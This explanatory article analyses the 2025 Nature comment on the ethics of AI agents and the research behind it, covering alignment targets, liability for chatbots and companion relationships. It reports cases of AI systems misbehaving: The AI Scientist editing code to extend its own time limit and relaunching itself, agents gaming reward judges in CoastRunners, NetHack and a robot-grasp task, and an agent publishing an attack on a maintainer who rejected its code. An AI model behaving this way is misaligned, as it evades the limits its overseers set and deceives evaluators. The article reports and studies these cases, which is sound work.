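# "We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents" (Gabriel, Keeling, Manzini and Evans, Nature, 2025)

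## The comment and the research behind it, 2020 to 2024

*We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* is a comment, an opinion article by specialists, in which Iason Gabriel, Geoff Keeling, Arianna Manzini and James Evans discuss AI systems that act on people's behalf. It contains no experiment of its own. *Nature* published it online on 4 August 2025 and in print three days later, on pages 38 to 40 of volume 644. All four writers had ties to Google, which develops such systems. Gabriel and Manzini were research scientists at Google DeepMind in London, and Keeling worked in Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team, also in London. Evans was a professor at the University of Chicago and the Santa Fe Institute, and a visiting faculty member of Keeling's team in Chicago.

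The comment defines an AI agent as a system able to "perceive and act on an environment in a goal-directed and autonomous way". The wording follows a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. A program that compares prices online, picks an item and pays for it would qualify, as would a robot that opens doors without instructions for each step. The definition classes a system as either an agent or not, although autonomy comes in degrees. A later *Nature* article, *Agentic profiles for effective AI governance* (2026), instead describes agents along four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, the complexity of their goals, and generality.

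The comment first discusses agents that misread instructions or serve malicious users, then the relationships people form with agents, and finally three steps for developers and policymakers. It mainly calls for scientists, scholars, engineers and policymakers to engage more with what a world full of agents would mean. Many of its claims get only one sentence each, and the reasoning behind them is in earlier work by the same people.

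### Whose values, and who chooses

The earliest piece of that work is Gabriel's (2020) *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, a philosophy paper on value alignment, the task of making an AI system behave in accordance with human values. Gabriel split the task into a technical part (how to get values into a machine reliably) and a normative part (which values, and whose). He doubted that engineers could solve the technical part first and load the values later, because the training method may narrow the choice of values. Reinforcement learning, for example, trains an agent by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, so it suits moral theories that also maximise something, such as utilitarianism. It accommodates rights less easily, because a right forbids certain acts however much good they would do in total.

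He then went through six things an AI system could align with, and found the first five wanting.

- **Instructions.** An agent that obeys literally repeats the mistake of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold. Gabriel's modern case is CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent circled endlessly for points and never finished the race. The same boat reappears in the 2025 comment.
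- **Intentions.** An agent that grasps what a person meant avoids Midas's problem, but people can mean to do foolish or harmful things.
- **Revealed preferences.** An agent could infer what people want from what they do. Many different goals fit the same behaviour, however, and people choose things that hurt them, hold preferences about how others should live, and learn to want less when they have had little.
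- **Informed preferences.** Full information and sound reasoning would remove mistakes. They would not remove malice.
- **Interests.** Aiming at what is objectively good for a person rules out helping with self-harm. It leaves open how to trade one person's good against another's, and theft may well serve the thief.
- **Values.** Here the agent does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines that.

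Gabriel preferred values because a moral principle can combine the other targets. John Stuart Mill's harm principle, for instance, lets people do as they wish unless they harm someone else. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that his definition of values is too vague to use, and instead defines them as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". This definition is easier to work with because researchers can ask people which criteria guided a real decision. However, it does not resolve conflicts between different people's criteria, which was the problem Gabriel cared about most.

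Gabriel's approach to that problem draws on the political philosopher John Rawls. He argued that even if someone discovered the true moral theory, evidence and argument would not persuade every reasonable person to accept it, and building it into a powerful technology would impose it on those who disagreed. He concluded that the task is to find principles that people can accept as fair despite their continuing disagreement, and in this sense he called alignment "political not metaphysical".

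He examined three routes to such principles. The first is to look for principles that people may already endorse for different reasons. He considered human rights the best candidate, but the most widely accepted rights mostly forbid things and give little guidance about what to pursue. The second is to ask what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel guessed that they would want safety, probably some human control, and perhaps priority for the worst-off. The third is to have people vote and deliberate, though mathematical results show that every rule for combining individual rankings violates at least one mild, reasonable condition. He recommended further work on all three and did not rank them.

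The three routes concern whole societies, but Gabriel had mostly pictured one person with one agent when he compared the six targets. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) said that the field as a whole had likewise tended to concentrate on the wishes of a single human operator.

### The 2024 report

In April 2024, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) published *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, which treats users, developers and society as separate parties. Gabriel, Manzini and Keeling led the group of 57 authors, mostly from Google DeepMind and Google Research. The report has 20 chapters and runs to more than 200 pages before the bibliography. Much of the technology it discusses did not exist yet, but the group argued that anyone who waits for certainty about the effects will probably be too late to change them. They also acknowledged that a document by experts would have blind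 spots, and said that the people affected should have a say in later work.

"The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" (2024) has a narrower subject than the comment. It defines an advanced AI assistant as an agent that people talk to in ordinary language and whose function is to plan and carry out actions for a user, in line with what that user expects. Because the definition is based on function, an assistant that sends the wrong email still counts as an assistant, though a malfunctioning one. A definition based on what the system can do would have to exclude it. Meeting the user's expectations also requires more than obedience. The assistant should avoid surprising the user, and check before doing anything the user might not foresee. The definition includes no moral test, so people can agree on what counts as an assistant even if they disagree about what assistants ought to do.

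Gabriel and colleagues drew six themes from the analysis:

1. Assistants could affect almost every part of life, down to the goals people set themselves.
2. Their autonomy makes misread instructions and deliberate misuse more dangerous.
3. Their human-like manner and their knowledge of the user invite misplaced trust, attachment and loss of privacy.
4. Across a society, they could distribute benefits unevenly and change how people cooperate.
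5. Existing tests mostly examine the model by itself, and so miss harms that arise between the model, its users and everyone else.
6. All of this needs more research, policy work and public discussion, which is the comment's central request in an earlier form.

The chapter on value alignment, by Gabriel and Keeling, starts from the popular formula that assistants should be helpful, honest and harmless, which Amanda Askell and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic proposed in 2021. Gabriel and Keeling granted that the formula had worked well for chatbots but raised five difficulties. Its list of harms is too short for systems that take actions as well as answer questions. It rests on human "interests" without defining them, so it cannot help when a user's wishes conflict with the user's health. It has no good way to settle conflicts between people, as when an honest answer exposes somebody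 else's secret; they thought rights should count for more in such cases than a weighing of good and bad consequences. It treats honesty as a means to human interests and has little to offer on justice or the environment. Finally, any developer who adopts it can be asked, "Who gave you the right to decide?" In *A Matter of Principle?*, a talk on a paper he wrote with Keeling, Gabriel (2025) went further and said the formula had the wrong kind of justification.

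Their replacement is a "tetradic" account with four parties: the AI agent, the user, the developer and society. Developers include companies, researchers and states, each with their own aims. Society includes people who never use the technology. An assistant can be misaligned in eight ways, each of which involves either *disproportionately* favouring one party at another's expense or harming the user or society while benefiting nobody.

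### A phone contract, worked through

The comment includes a request that can be used to test the account: "get me a better mobile phone contract". The agent would fetch a list from a price-comparison site, choose the best option, authorise the switch, cancel the old contract and arrange to pay the cancellation fee from the user's bank account. The details that follow are invented.

A user pays £30 a month for a phone contract, and leaving it costs £24. The agent finds two contracts with equal coverage. The plain contract costs £18 a month and earns the agent's developer nothing. The commission contract costs £20 a month, and its phone network pays the developer £40 for each new customer. The agent picks the commission contract, which would save the user 12 × £10 − £24 = £96 in the first year. The plain contract would save 12 × £12 − £24 = £120.

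All eight failures could occur somewhere in a service like this.

| Failure | Example from Gabriel and colleagues | Invented phone-contract version |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the agent over the user | Manipulating the user to serve the agent's goals | Training rewarded completed switches, so the agent talks the user into one that saves nothing |
| Favours the agent over society | Manipulating the user at a social cost, such as misinformation | The agent gives users false stories about a network to prompt more switches |
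| Favours the user over society | Letting the user dominate others or pass costs on to them | The agent hops between new-customer discounts, and networks raise prices for everyone without an agent |
| Favours the developer over the user | Manipulating the user to serve the developer's goals | The agent hides the plain contract to earn the £40 |
| Favours the developer over society | Creating undue risk or undermining valuable institutions | The agent lists only networks that pay commission, and smaller ones close |
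| Favours society over the user | Limiting freedom unduly for a goal such as national security | The state allows agents to choose only networks that hand over call records |
| Harms the user, benefits nobody | The technology breaks | The agent cancels the old contract too early and the user loses the phone number |
| Harms society, benefits nobody | The technology is unfair or socially destructive | The agent works badly for people with poor credit records, and nobody profits from the flaw |

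Two further cases are missing from the list on purpose. In the first, the user reads the agent's comparison and then signs up for the plain contract alone, so the developer earns nothing. Gabriel and Keeling would call such a system commercially shaky rather than misaligned. In the second, the user frustrates the agent's own goals, which Gabriel and Keeling don't count as a wrong because they assume that the agent has no moral standing. The list also omits the agent that gains at its developer's expense. This omission is harder to explain, because the comment itself warns that agents might deceive the people running experiments with them.

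Hiding the plain contract is clearly wrong. Suppose the agent shows both contracts, discloses the commission, and recommends the commission contract as its default. Does this favour the developer disproportionately? The user is £96 better off than under the old contract but £24 worse off than under the plain one. However, the commission may be what keeps the agent free to use. If the developer charged £30 a year instead of taking commissions, the plain contract would leave the user with £90, £6 less than the commission contract does. A developer could also add its £40 commission to the user's £96 to get a total gain of £136, against £120 for the plain contract, with the user keeping about 71% of the larger sum. But that sum leaves out the network, which pays the £40 and will probably recover it from its customers.

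Each comparison is arithmetically correct, and the word "disproportionately" does not specify which one to use. Gabriel and colleagues accept that the word is not enough on its own. They suggest that intuition will often settle the question, and it would if the user saved £5 while the developer took £200. Otherwise the standard has to come from laws, rights and principles that a society has reached through a fair process, which was also the conclusion of the 2020 paper.

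Some candidate standards do help with the case. According to the alignment chapter, an assistant is aligned with its user when it benefits the user on request and in the way the user expects. An undisclosed commission fails that test, since few people expect their own agent to take money from the seller. Disclosure tells users to expect the commission, but it does nothing for customers who have no agent and help to fund the £40. In an essay on justice for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Gabriel asks for particular attention to the worst-off, a standard that would cover those customers.

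Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that general principles rarely settle how they should be applied, and points to findings that in a substantial share of the human judgements used to train models, the stated principles conflict or favour neither answer. Agreeing to "put the user first", for example, doesn't settle whether the commission is acceptable. The commission is wrong if the user's good means the lowest bill this year, but acceptable if a free agent is worth £24. The four-party account is good at showing who might lose out for whose benefit, but someone still has to decide how much is too much.

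### From twenty chapters to three pages

Much of the comment condenses the report. The definition of an agent is almost unchanged. The comment's second part draws on the report's chapter on appropriate relationships, and two of its three proposed steps draw on the chapters on evaluation and cooperation. In *The ethics of advanced AI assistants*, which announced the report for Google DeepMind, Gabriel and Manzini (2024) asked readers to imagine millions of assistants dealing with one another; the comment refers to millions of autonomous agents. The closing thought is also similar. In 2024 the path of the technology was "in large part a product of the choices we make now", while in 2025 it "will be a product of the choices people make now", without the qualification "in large part".

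The comment reduces the four-party account to one sentence, which says that agents should align with users' well-being and society's norms as well as with the intentions of users and developers. It leaves out the idea that these can conflict. In the phone case, the user intends to save as much as possible and the developer intends to earn commission, yet under this sentence the agent should respect both intentions.

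The comment also omits whole subjects that have their own chapters in the report. One chapter, on access, covers people who have no assistant, people whose assistant serves them badly, and people who must use a poor one to reach public services. Another covers misinformation, including assistants that reinforce users' existing political biases, and a third covers energy use and carbon emissions. The comment mentions deepfakes and cloned voices, but as tools for scams. It keeps little of the economics chapter, which covers jobs and inequality, beyond a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey that generative AI could add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year. The comment is only three pages long, but much of what it omits concerns people who do not use agents, and they were a large part of the reason for adding society to the account. It also reduces the report's discussion of public deliberation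 about values to a call for regulation that comes from "continuing collaboration involving developers, users, policymakers and ethicists".

The comment makes a more pointed argument than the report, with three steps in place of 24 recommendations. It also covers more, since the report dealt with conversational assistants and the comment deals with agents of any kind, including robots. Along with hypothetical cases, it describes recorded ones: an airline's chatbot that offered a discount by mistake, and a research agent that tried to rewrite the code enforcing its time limit. As a starting rule for oversight, it proposes that an agent should not do anything its user could not legally do.

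## Agents that act for people: mistakes, misuse and responsibility

The airline case in *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* began in November 2022, when Jake Moffatt needed a flight from Vancouver to Toronto after a grandmother's death. A chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly told Moffatt that customers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt booked flights and applied in time, but got no refund. The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, ruled on the dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

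Air Canada's chatbot misdescribed how to claim an existing discount, and the Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. It found that Air Canada owed its customer, Moffatt, a duty of care, carelessly gave misleading information, and caused a loss when Moffatt reasonably relied on it. Air Canada argued that the correct rule was elsewhere on its site, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. The comment is slightly inaccurate in saying that the chatbot "mistakenly decided to offer" a discount and that the tribunal held the airline to that promise. The difference matters for later cases because a company must keep a binding promise however careful it was, but if accused of negligence it can try to show that it took reasonable care.

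The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, which it calculated as the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. The case is weak evidence about AI agents because Air Canada never explained what kind of software the chatbot was, and Moffatt did the booking. Barry Sookman's legal commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) calls the ruling an incremental development of earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

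### A lagoon and a time limit

Gabriel and his co-authors used CoastRunners, a boat-racing game also discussed in his 2020 paper, as an example of a goal that went wrong. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei first described the case in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The game gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress, and Clark and Amodei had assumed that a high score would mean a finished race. Instead, their agent found a lagoon and circled there, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20% more than human players.

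The comment reports this accurately, but the mistake was the researchers', because nothing in the training rewarded the agent for finishing. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) add in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 such episodes, that the scoring was only part of the problem. The same scoring would probably not have produced the endless circling if there had been no lagoon or if the targets had been in other places. Developers therefore have to check the scoring rule together with the agent's environment, but the open web is too large an environment to check.

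Dharna and colleagues doubt that the knowledge built into today's language models, such as what a race is for, is enough to avoid this trap. In one of their cases, researchers used a language model to judge progress while training an agent on the dungeon game NetHack. The agent was supposed to reach a character called the Oracle several levels down. Instead, it stayed on the first level and ate a yellow mould that causes hallucinations, which made monsters change appearance at random. When one of them looked like the Oracle, the scoring program recorded a success. This gave the agent a recorded success rate of 40%. Earlier, weaker agents had never found this loophole.

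The time-limit case is closer to the agents people now use. The AI Scientist uses language models to propose machine-learning experiments, write and run the code, and write up the results. Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, reported that when experiments overran their time limit, the system sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. In the comment's version, it tried to remove the limit altogether "instead of completing the task". The behaviour Lu and colleagues reported is milder, since more time would have helped the system complete the task.

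Gabriel and his co-authors also present such acts as "strictly out of bounds", but this setup had "minimal direct sandboxing", which means that little separated the system's code from the rest of the machine. A time limit that an agent can edit looks like any other line of code unless something marks it as fixed. Other incidents look more like mistakes. One run kept relaunching itself until a person stepped in, and another saved its progress so often that it used nearly a terabyte of storage. The same freedom also helped when Lu and colleagues forgot to create a results folder for one set of experiments, as every run that produced a paper corrected the omission. They nevertheless recommended strict containment, with limits on storage and internet access. A later paper on the system, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), still reports minimal sandboxing and attempts to extend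 the time limit.

### When an agent should ask

In a more ordinary example from the comment, a lawyer tells an assistant to circulate a legal brief for feedback, and the assistant doesn't recognize that only the in-house team should see it. Asking who should see the brief would have prevented the breach, but an assistant that asked about everything would save no time. The comment proposes check-ins for high-stakes decisions but gives no way to identify them.

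One simple rule is that an agent should ask the user before acting whenever the expected harm from a mistake exceeds the burden of the question. The rule and figures here are invented for illustration. Let *p* be the probability that acting without asking goes wrong, *C* the harm if it does, and *k* the burden of interrupting the user. If an answer always prevents the mistake, the agent should ask when *p* × *C* > *k*.

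| Task | *p* | *C* | *p* × *C* | *k* | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the brief | 2% | £50,000 | £1,000 | £10 | Yes |
| Book a meeting room | 20% | £5 | £1 | £10 | No |
| Send the brief, on the agent's own estimate | 0.01% | £50,000 | £5 | £10 | No |

Asking a question costs £10, which is two minutes of the lawyer's time at £300 an hour. The agent should ask about the brief but not about the room, even though it is ten times more likely to get the room wrong. With £50,000 at stake, asking about the brief is worthwhile if more than one brief in 5,000 would otherwise go astray.

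The rule fails in the last row because the agent has to estimate *p* itself, and the assistant in the comment didn't notice that any restriction applied. If it puts the risk at one in 10,000, it follows the rule correctly and still sends the brief to the wrong people.

The lawyer's firm could avoid this by deciding in advance which actions need approval however confident the agent is, such as sending a document outside the firm. Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *(No) Separation of Concerns*, reviewed 33 philosophy papers on AI agents and gave software teams similar advice. They point out that many ethical choices look like technical details, such as how long a new feature keeps people's data. An agent can make such a choice and a developer can approve the code, perhaps without anyone having thought about it. But a person who must approve forty documents a day will probably stop reading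 them, so Cheong and colleagues tell teams to keep each piece of an agent's work small enough to review.

### Nothing illegal for the user

Asking the user for approval does not prevent misuse when the user has bad intentions. Gabriel and colleagues warn of phishing, large-scale cyberattacks, and scams that use cloned voices or deepfake video. Their starting rule, that an agent should do nothing its user could not legally do, suits these cases well because fraud is illegal with or without a cloned voice, and nobody has to settle a moral theory before applying the rule. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, including Gabriel, argue in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) that democratic law has a public legitimacy that company policies lack. They too treat the law as a minimum, or "lower bound".

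O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) develop a similar idea in more detail in *Law-Following AI*. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that serve their users loyally and break the law whenever that is useful. They want the law to place duties directly on agents and to require developers to design them to refuse illegal orders. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical study of the proposal, traces it to ordinary agency law, which assumes that human agents must obey the law whatever their employer wants.

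For agents used in government, O'Keefe and colleagues would go further than the comment and require proof that an agent follows the law before anyone deploys it. Immunity rules often protect officials and the state from lawsuits, so the threat of liability deters them less. Elsewhere, they don't insist that agents obey every law, since a ban on murder matters more than a ban on jaywalking. They would let an agent take some legal risk, and they think legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop. The comment's rule covers "any action" and makes no such exceptions.

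It also needs a way to handle unclear law, as the comment acknowledges. O'Keefe and colleagues consider letting an agent rely on its own interpretation of the law, but it might then act on a radically unorthodox one. The agent could instead predict how a court would rule, but courts rarely hear cases about some of the rules that bind governments, and the prediction would have to ignore the agent's chances of hiding evidence or bribing the judge. Kolt and colleagues also ask whose law applies when the user, the developer, the server and the affected person are in different places. The comment's wording suggests that the user's law applies, which would do little to help a victim in a country with stricter rules.

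Some legal acts do harm only in large numbers. Suppose that 10,000 people each have an agent that reserves five restaurant tables for Saturday and cancels four of them an hour before dinner. One person who did this would be a nuisance, but together the agents would hold 50,000 tables for 10,000 dinners, harming restaurants and anyone who books without an agent. The comment's rule compares each agent only with its own user, so it doesn't account for this combined effect.

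In licensed professions, what is legal depends on who the user is. For example, only the doctor, not the patient, may prescribe medicine. Under the comment's rule, an agent could therefore prescribe on a doctor's behalf, even though it never had the training required for the doctor's licence, but it could not do so on a patient's behalf, however capable it was.

In the comment's medical example, an anxious user describes symptoms to an assistant. The assistant can usefully point to general health resources, but personalised suggestions about diagnosis or treatment could do harm because the system misses subtle signals that a clinician would notice. Suppose a state went further and let an AI system prescribe acne creams from a short list, without a doctor's visit. A physician would check the prescriptions of the first 500 patients and only a sample after that.

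If the patient counts as the user, the comment's rule would forbid this invented scheme, because patients cannot lawfully prescribe for themselves. The state could avoid this problem by approving the system's use directly. The short list of creams would address part of the concern raised in the comment by limiting the damage from a wrong choice. The physician's review would be less likely to catch rare errors. If the system made a serious mistake with one patient in 1,000, there would be a 61% chance that the first 500 patients included no such case. A physician who reviews only a written record could also miss the signals that Gabriel and his co-authors had in mind.

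### Two technical hopes

Gabriel and colleagues recommend bringing agents closer to what people want through preference-based fine-tuning, in which people compare a model's responses and further training favours the ones they prefer. In 2016, Clark and Amodei similarly suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from going in circles.

Dharna and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which researchers trained a robot hand on human judgements. People watched clips of the hand and judged whether it was grasping an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to hold it. The researchers solved this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. In another case, a team at OpenAI accidentally overtrained a language model to score well on a second model, which predicted whether people would rate a text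 as positive. Every story the language model wrote then turned into a wedding party. At least once, it ended the story it was telling and began an unrelated one about a wedding. Training on feedback rewards whatever gets a high rating from the judges, or from a model that predicts their ratings, and this can differ from what people want.

Dharna and colleagues also describe a project that searched for prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers. A second model scored how likely each answer was to be unsafe. The search found prompts that led this scoring model to mistake safe answers for unsafe ones, and filled its collection with them. The researchers switched to a judge that compared answers instead of scoring them, which was harder to fool. Preference-based fine-tuning also starts from comparisons, but judges who compare can still be fooled, as people were in the robot hand experiment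 when they chose the better of two clips.

Gabriel and his co-authors also had hopes for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. They thought that it could help to detect deception in real time, and that developers could then find and neutralise "bad circuits". Looking inside a model is worthwhile because, as Dharna and colleagues point out, a neural network can carry out computations that its written output does not reveal. Kolt and colleagues think that methods for explaining AI decisions, such as monitoring the reasoning a model writes out, could support human oversight, but that these methods are often unreliable and give a poor account of why a model produced its output. Repairing a model is probably harder than detecting deception, because developers must also know which part of the model to change.

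### Who answers for an agent

Some mistakes will get past both training and monitoring, and Gabriel et al. (2025) say that people need to know who is responsible for them. They call for action logs and ways to obtain redress, but they do not say who should pay. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, defines accountability as a forum's ability to demand information about an agent's actions, discuss it, and impose a sanction. Moffatt had such a forum because the Civil Resolution Tribunal could question Air Canada and order it to pay. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal understood this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It called this "a remarkable submission" and replied that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website.

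Adam Schiavi, a critical-care physician and bioethicist, calls this kind of excuse "responsibility laundering". In his Undark opinion article *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* (2026), he argues that legal personhood for AI would make the excuse official. His example is Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps to maintain the programming library Matplotlib. Shambaugh rejected code from an AI agent, which then researched him and published an attack on him on its blog. The person responsible for the agent later contacted him anonymously and said the agent had acted on its own with little oversight. If the agent were a legal person, its owner could point to it as the culprit, but Schiavi argues that an agent cannot truly bear a punishment, repair the damage or ask for forgiveness.

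The argument is less convincing against limited kinds of personhood. Companies are legal persons, and the tribunal could still order one to pay Moffatt. An agent with money or insurance could also compensate people, although its owner would have a reason to give it little of either. Under O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal, agents would have legal duties without needing personhood or rights, and the people who build or use lawless agents could still face fines and lawsuits.

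Under Schiavi's alternative, "authorized agency", each agent has an "authority envelope" that specifies what it may do, to whom, with what data, and when it must stop or consult its owner. A publicly named "human-of-record" authorises the envelope and remains answerable even if the agent acts outside it. This person can always pause or disable the agent, and a traceable record links its actions to whoever authorised them.

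The scheme would have helped the lawyer. If the envelope had let the assistant send briefs only to in-house staff, and the software had enforced that limit, the assistant could not have sent the document to anyone else, however low it rated the risk. With the scheme in place, Shambaugh would have known whom to hold responsible.

Schiavi's scheme works less well when the fault is in the software. The human-of-record answers for everything, but a lawyer in that role cannot retrain an assistant that ignores its limits, as its developer can. The 2024 report's four-party account treats the developer as a separate party for reasons like this. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) lists four remedies for a failure: correcting the error, compensation, sanctions, and a guarantee that it will not happen again. A lawyer could pay compensation, but only someone who controls the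 software can give the guarantee. Air Canada could do both, and in February 2023 it told Moffatt that it had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. When a law firm uses another company's assistant, the firm can pay compensation but the other company controls the software, and Schiavi's scheme makes only the user's side answerable.

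## Relationships between people and AI agents

*We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents* cites a change to Replika, an AI companion app, as a sign that intimate relationships with agents can cause emotional harm. Roughly half of Replika's users treat their companion as a romantic partner. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the company behind the app, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Luka then removed erotic role play for users everywhere, without warning. Companions that used to flirt now replied, "let's change the subject". The paper mentions a user who compared the change to a partner being "lobotomized". Seven weeks later, Luka let people who had joined before February go back to the old version.

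De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, measured the reaction to the update in 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from 23 per day before the update to 141 per day after it, while positive ones rose from 24 to 60. The total number of posts that mentioned a mental-health problem rose from 4 before the update to 63 after it, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of posts, and the number containing the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321. People who post about Replika are probably more attached to it than most users. In a separate survey of 101 users, also recruited on Reddit, participants rated their companion above a close friend and below a close family member for closeness, support and satisfaction. These participants were hardly typical, since they felt about as close to their colleagues as to apps and brands.

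To test cause and effect, De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of various AI companions to imagine an update and rate how much they would mourn the original on a 100-point scale. The average rating was 8 when the companion stayed the same, 51 when it turned cold and rejected them, and 39 when it turned cold but the company let users restore the old version. In another experiment, users who imagined an upgrade that made the companion more capable but also in love with over 600 other people gave an average rating of 40, compared with 14 for no change. These losses were imaginary, but the results fit what happened after Luka's update, and they suggest that letting users restore the old companion only partly reduces their sense of loss.

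### The minimal standard

The 2024 report by Gabriel and colleagues has a chapter on relationships between people and AI assistants, and *The Code That Binds Us* (2024), by Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, develops it further. Both works describe how assistants differ from earlier software. Assistants sound human, can remember a user for months and can act without step-by-step instructions. People may come to depend on them for many daily tasks. Assistants are also so general that their role is unclear. For example, a young person who uses an AI tutor to learn coding may start confiding in it, but a confidant needs different safeguards from a tutor.

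Both works use "appropriate" in a weak sense. A relationship is appropriate unless it violates one of four values drawn from human relationships. Beyond that, people can decide for themselves what they want from an AI system, if anything. The comment keeps the four values but words them as goals.

| Value | What the 2024 works warn against | What the comment asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Disturbing content and bad advice | A relationship that benefits the user |
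| Autonomy | Exploiting emotional dependence | User control over how deep and intense the relationship gets |
| Care | Letting people rely on an assistant without a commitment to their needs | Attention to the user's needs over a sustained period |
| Flourishing | Limiting people's chances to grow | Agents that complement human relationships and do not replace them |

Manzini and colleagues illustrate their argument about care with a visually impaired person who doesn't register for a healthcare programme that helps with getting around the city, because an AI assistant already does this. If the developer then withdraws the assistant, the person has no help from either. Manzini and colleagues conclude that the moral reasons behind a doctor's or therapist's duty of care plausibly apply to developers too, although the same professional rules may not.

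Gabriel et al. also say that people could become more attached to AI agents because agents can act. An agent could buy its user a present or, through smart glasses, "be present" at a graduation, and so share more of the user's life than a chatbot does. Gabriel et al. cite no evidence that the ability to act deepens attachment, and the trials described below tested systems that could only talk.

### Flourishing and paternalism

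Flourishing is the hardest of the four values to fit into a minimal standard. In 2024, Manzini and colleagues worried that flattering, frictionless assistants might stop people from growing. They wanted assistants to support growth for users who wished it, and said that nobody has to want self-improvement from an assistant. In the 2025 comment, Gabriel and colleagues drop this condition and say that agents should be "a complement to, not a surrogate for, human relationships".

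One Replika user, quoted in both 2024 works, wants the opposite. The user says other people come with "baggage, attitude, ego", but with a companion "I'm in control, and I can do what I want". On the minimal reading, the developer must not exploit this user's attachment or design the companion to drive other people away. On the comment's reading, the relationship already falls short because it replaces human company, even if the user is content. An agent built to that standard would nudge the user towards people they have chosen to avoid, which is paternalistic and conflicts with the comment's own requirement to respect autonomy.

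Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues offer a possible reply in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025). They argue that a user's relationship with an AI system changes what the user wants. Socioaffective alignment means judging the system by how it behaves within that relationship, where user and system influence each other. The main danger is "social reward hacking", in which a system uses social cues to get longer conversations or better ratings in ways that harm the user's long-term well-being. On this view, the conflict is between what the user wants now and what they will want later, so a developer need not claim to know better than the user. An agent could refuse to do a task so that its user keeps the skill, or argue for healthier habits, but such persuasion is acceptable only "if this is sought by the user".

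This restores the condition from 2024, but the reasoning can become circular, because a companion that has spent a year shaping what someone wants may also have shaped their wish to be left alone with it. Kirk and colleagues accept that legitimate change is hard to tell from undue influence. A developer could ask users what limits they want before any attachment forms, and ask again later. Someone who gives the same answer both times has a strong claim to be left alone. If the answers differ, the developer shouldn't automatically follow the earlier one, since people also learn from a relationship what they value. But it would at least be weighing the user's own answers rather than applying its own idea of a good life.

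### Evidence from trials

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 people. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a type of chatbot (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). Participants who used the chatbot longer each day were lonelier and socialised less with other people. However, participants chose how long to talk, so lonely people may have talked more.

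In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomised how warm a chatbot was. They trained a "steering vector", a pattern that makes a language model more relationship-seeking when added to its internal activity and colder when subtracted. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and took an interest in the user. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 had a single conversation and completed a final survey a month later. The table gives the average difference between the warm and cold versions in the main trial, on 100-point scales.

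| Participants' rating | Warm versions minus cold versions |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (no clear difference) |
| Sadness when conversations end | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.7 |

The warm versions' lead in engagement shrank from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 in the twentieth. Participants' sadness at parting grew, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. They also felt less understood as the weeks went by. Four weeks of use did not discernibly improve their psychosocial health.

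These effects are modest, and the participants weren't looking for a companion, so the trial doesn't show what happens to someone who has used Replika for years. It does support the worry about social reward hacking, because a developer who trains a model on ratings of single conversations will overestimate how engaging people find a warm model later. The developer could correct this without a theory of flourishing by asking the same people to rate the model again in week four.

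Talking about emotional topics instead of politics raised reliance by 8.6 points, about three times as much as making the model warmer did, so making it colder would still leave much of the reliance. Giving the model access to earlier conversations made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it. The Nature comment predicts that shared history will make these relationships more immersive, but a month may be too short to show this effect.

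*Living with AI Companions* (2026) covers a longer period. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for talking to AI characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. It linked sustained companionship to less contact with other people and, through that, to lower well-being. The comment's flourishing requirement is meant to prevent this pattern. However, the study was observational, and people who are already withdrawing from others may turn to AI companions.

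### When a developer withdraws a companion

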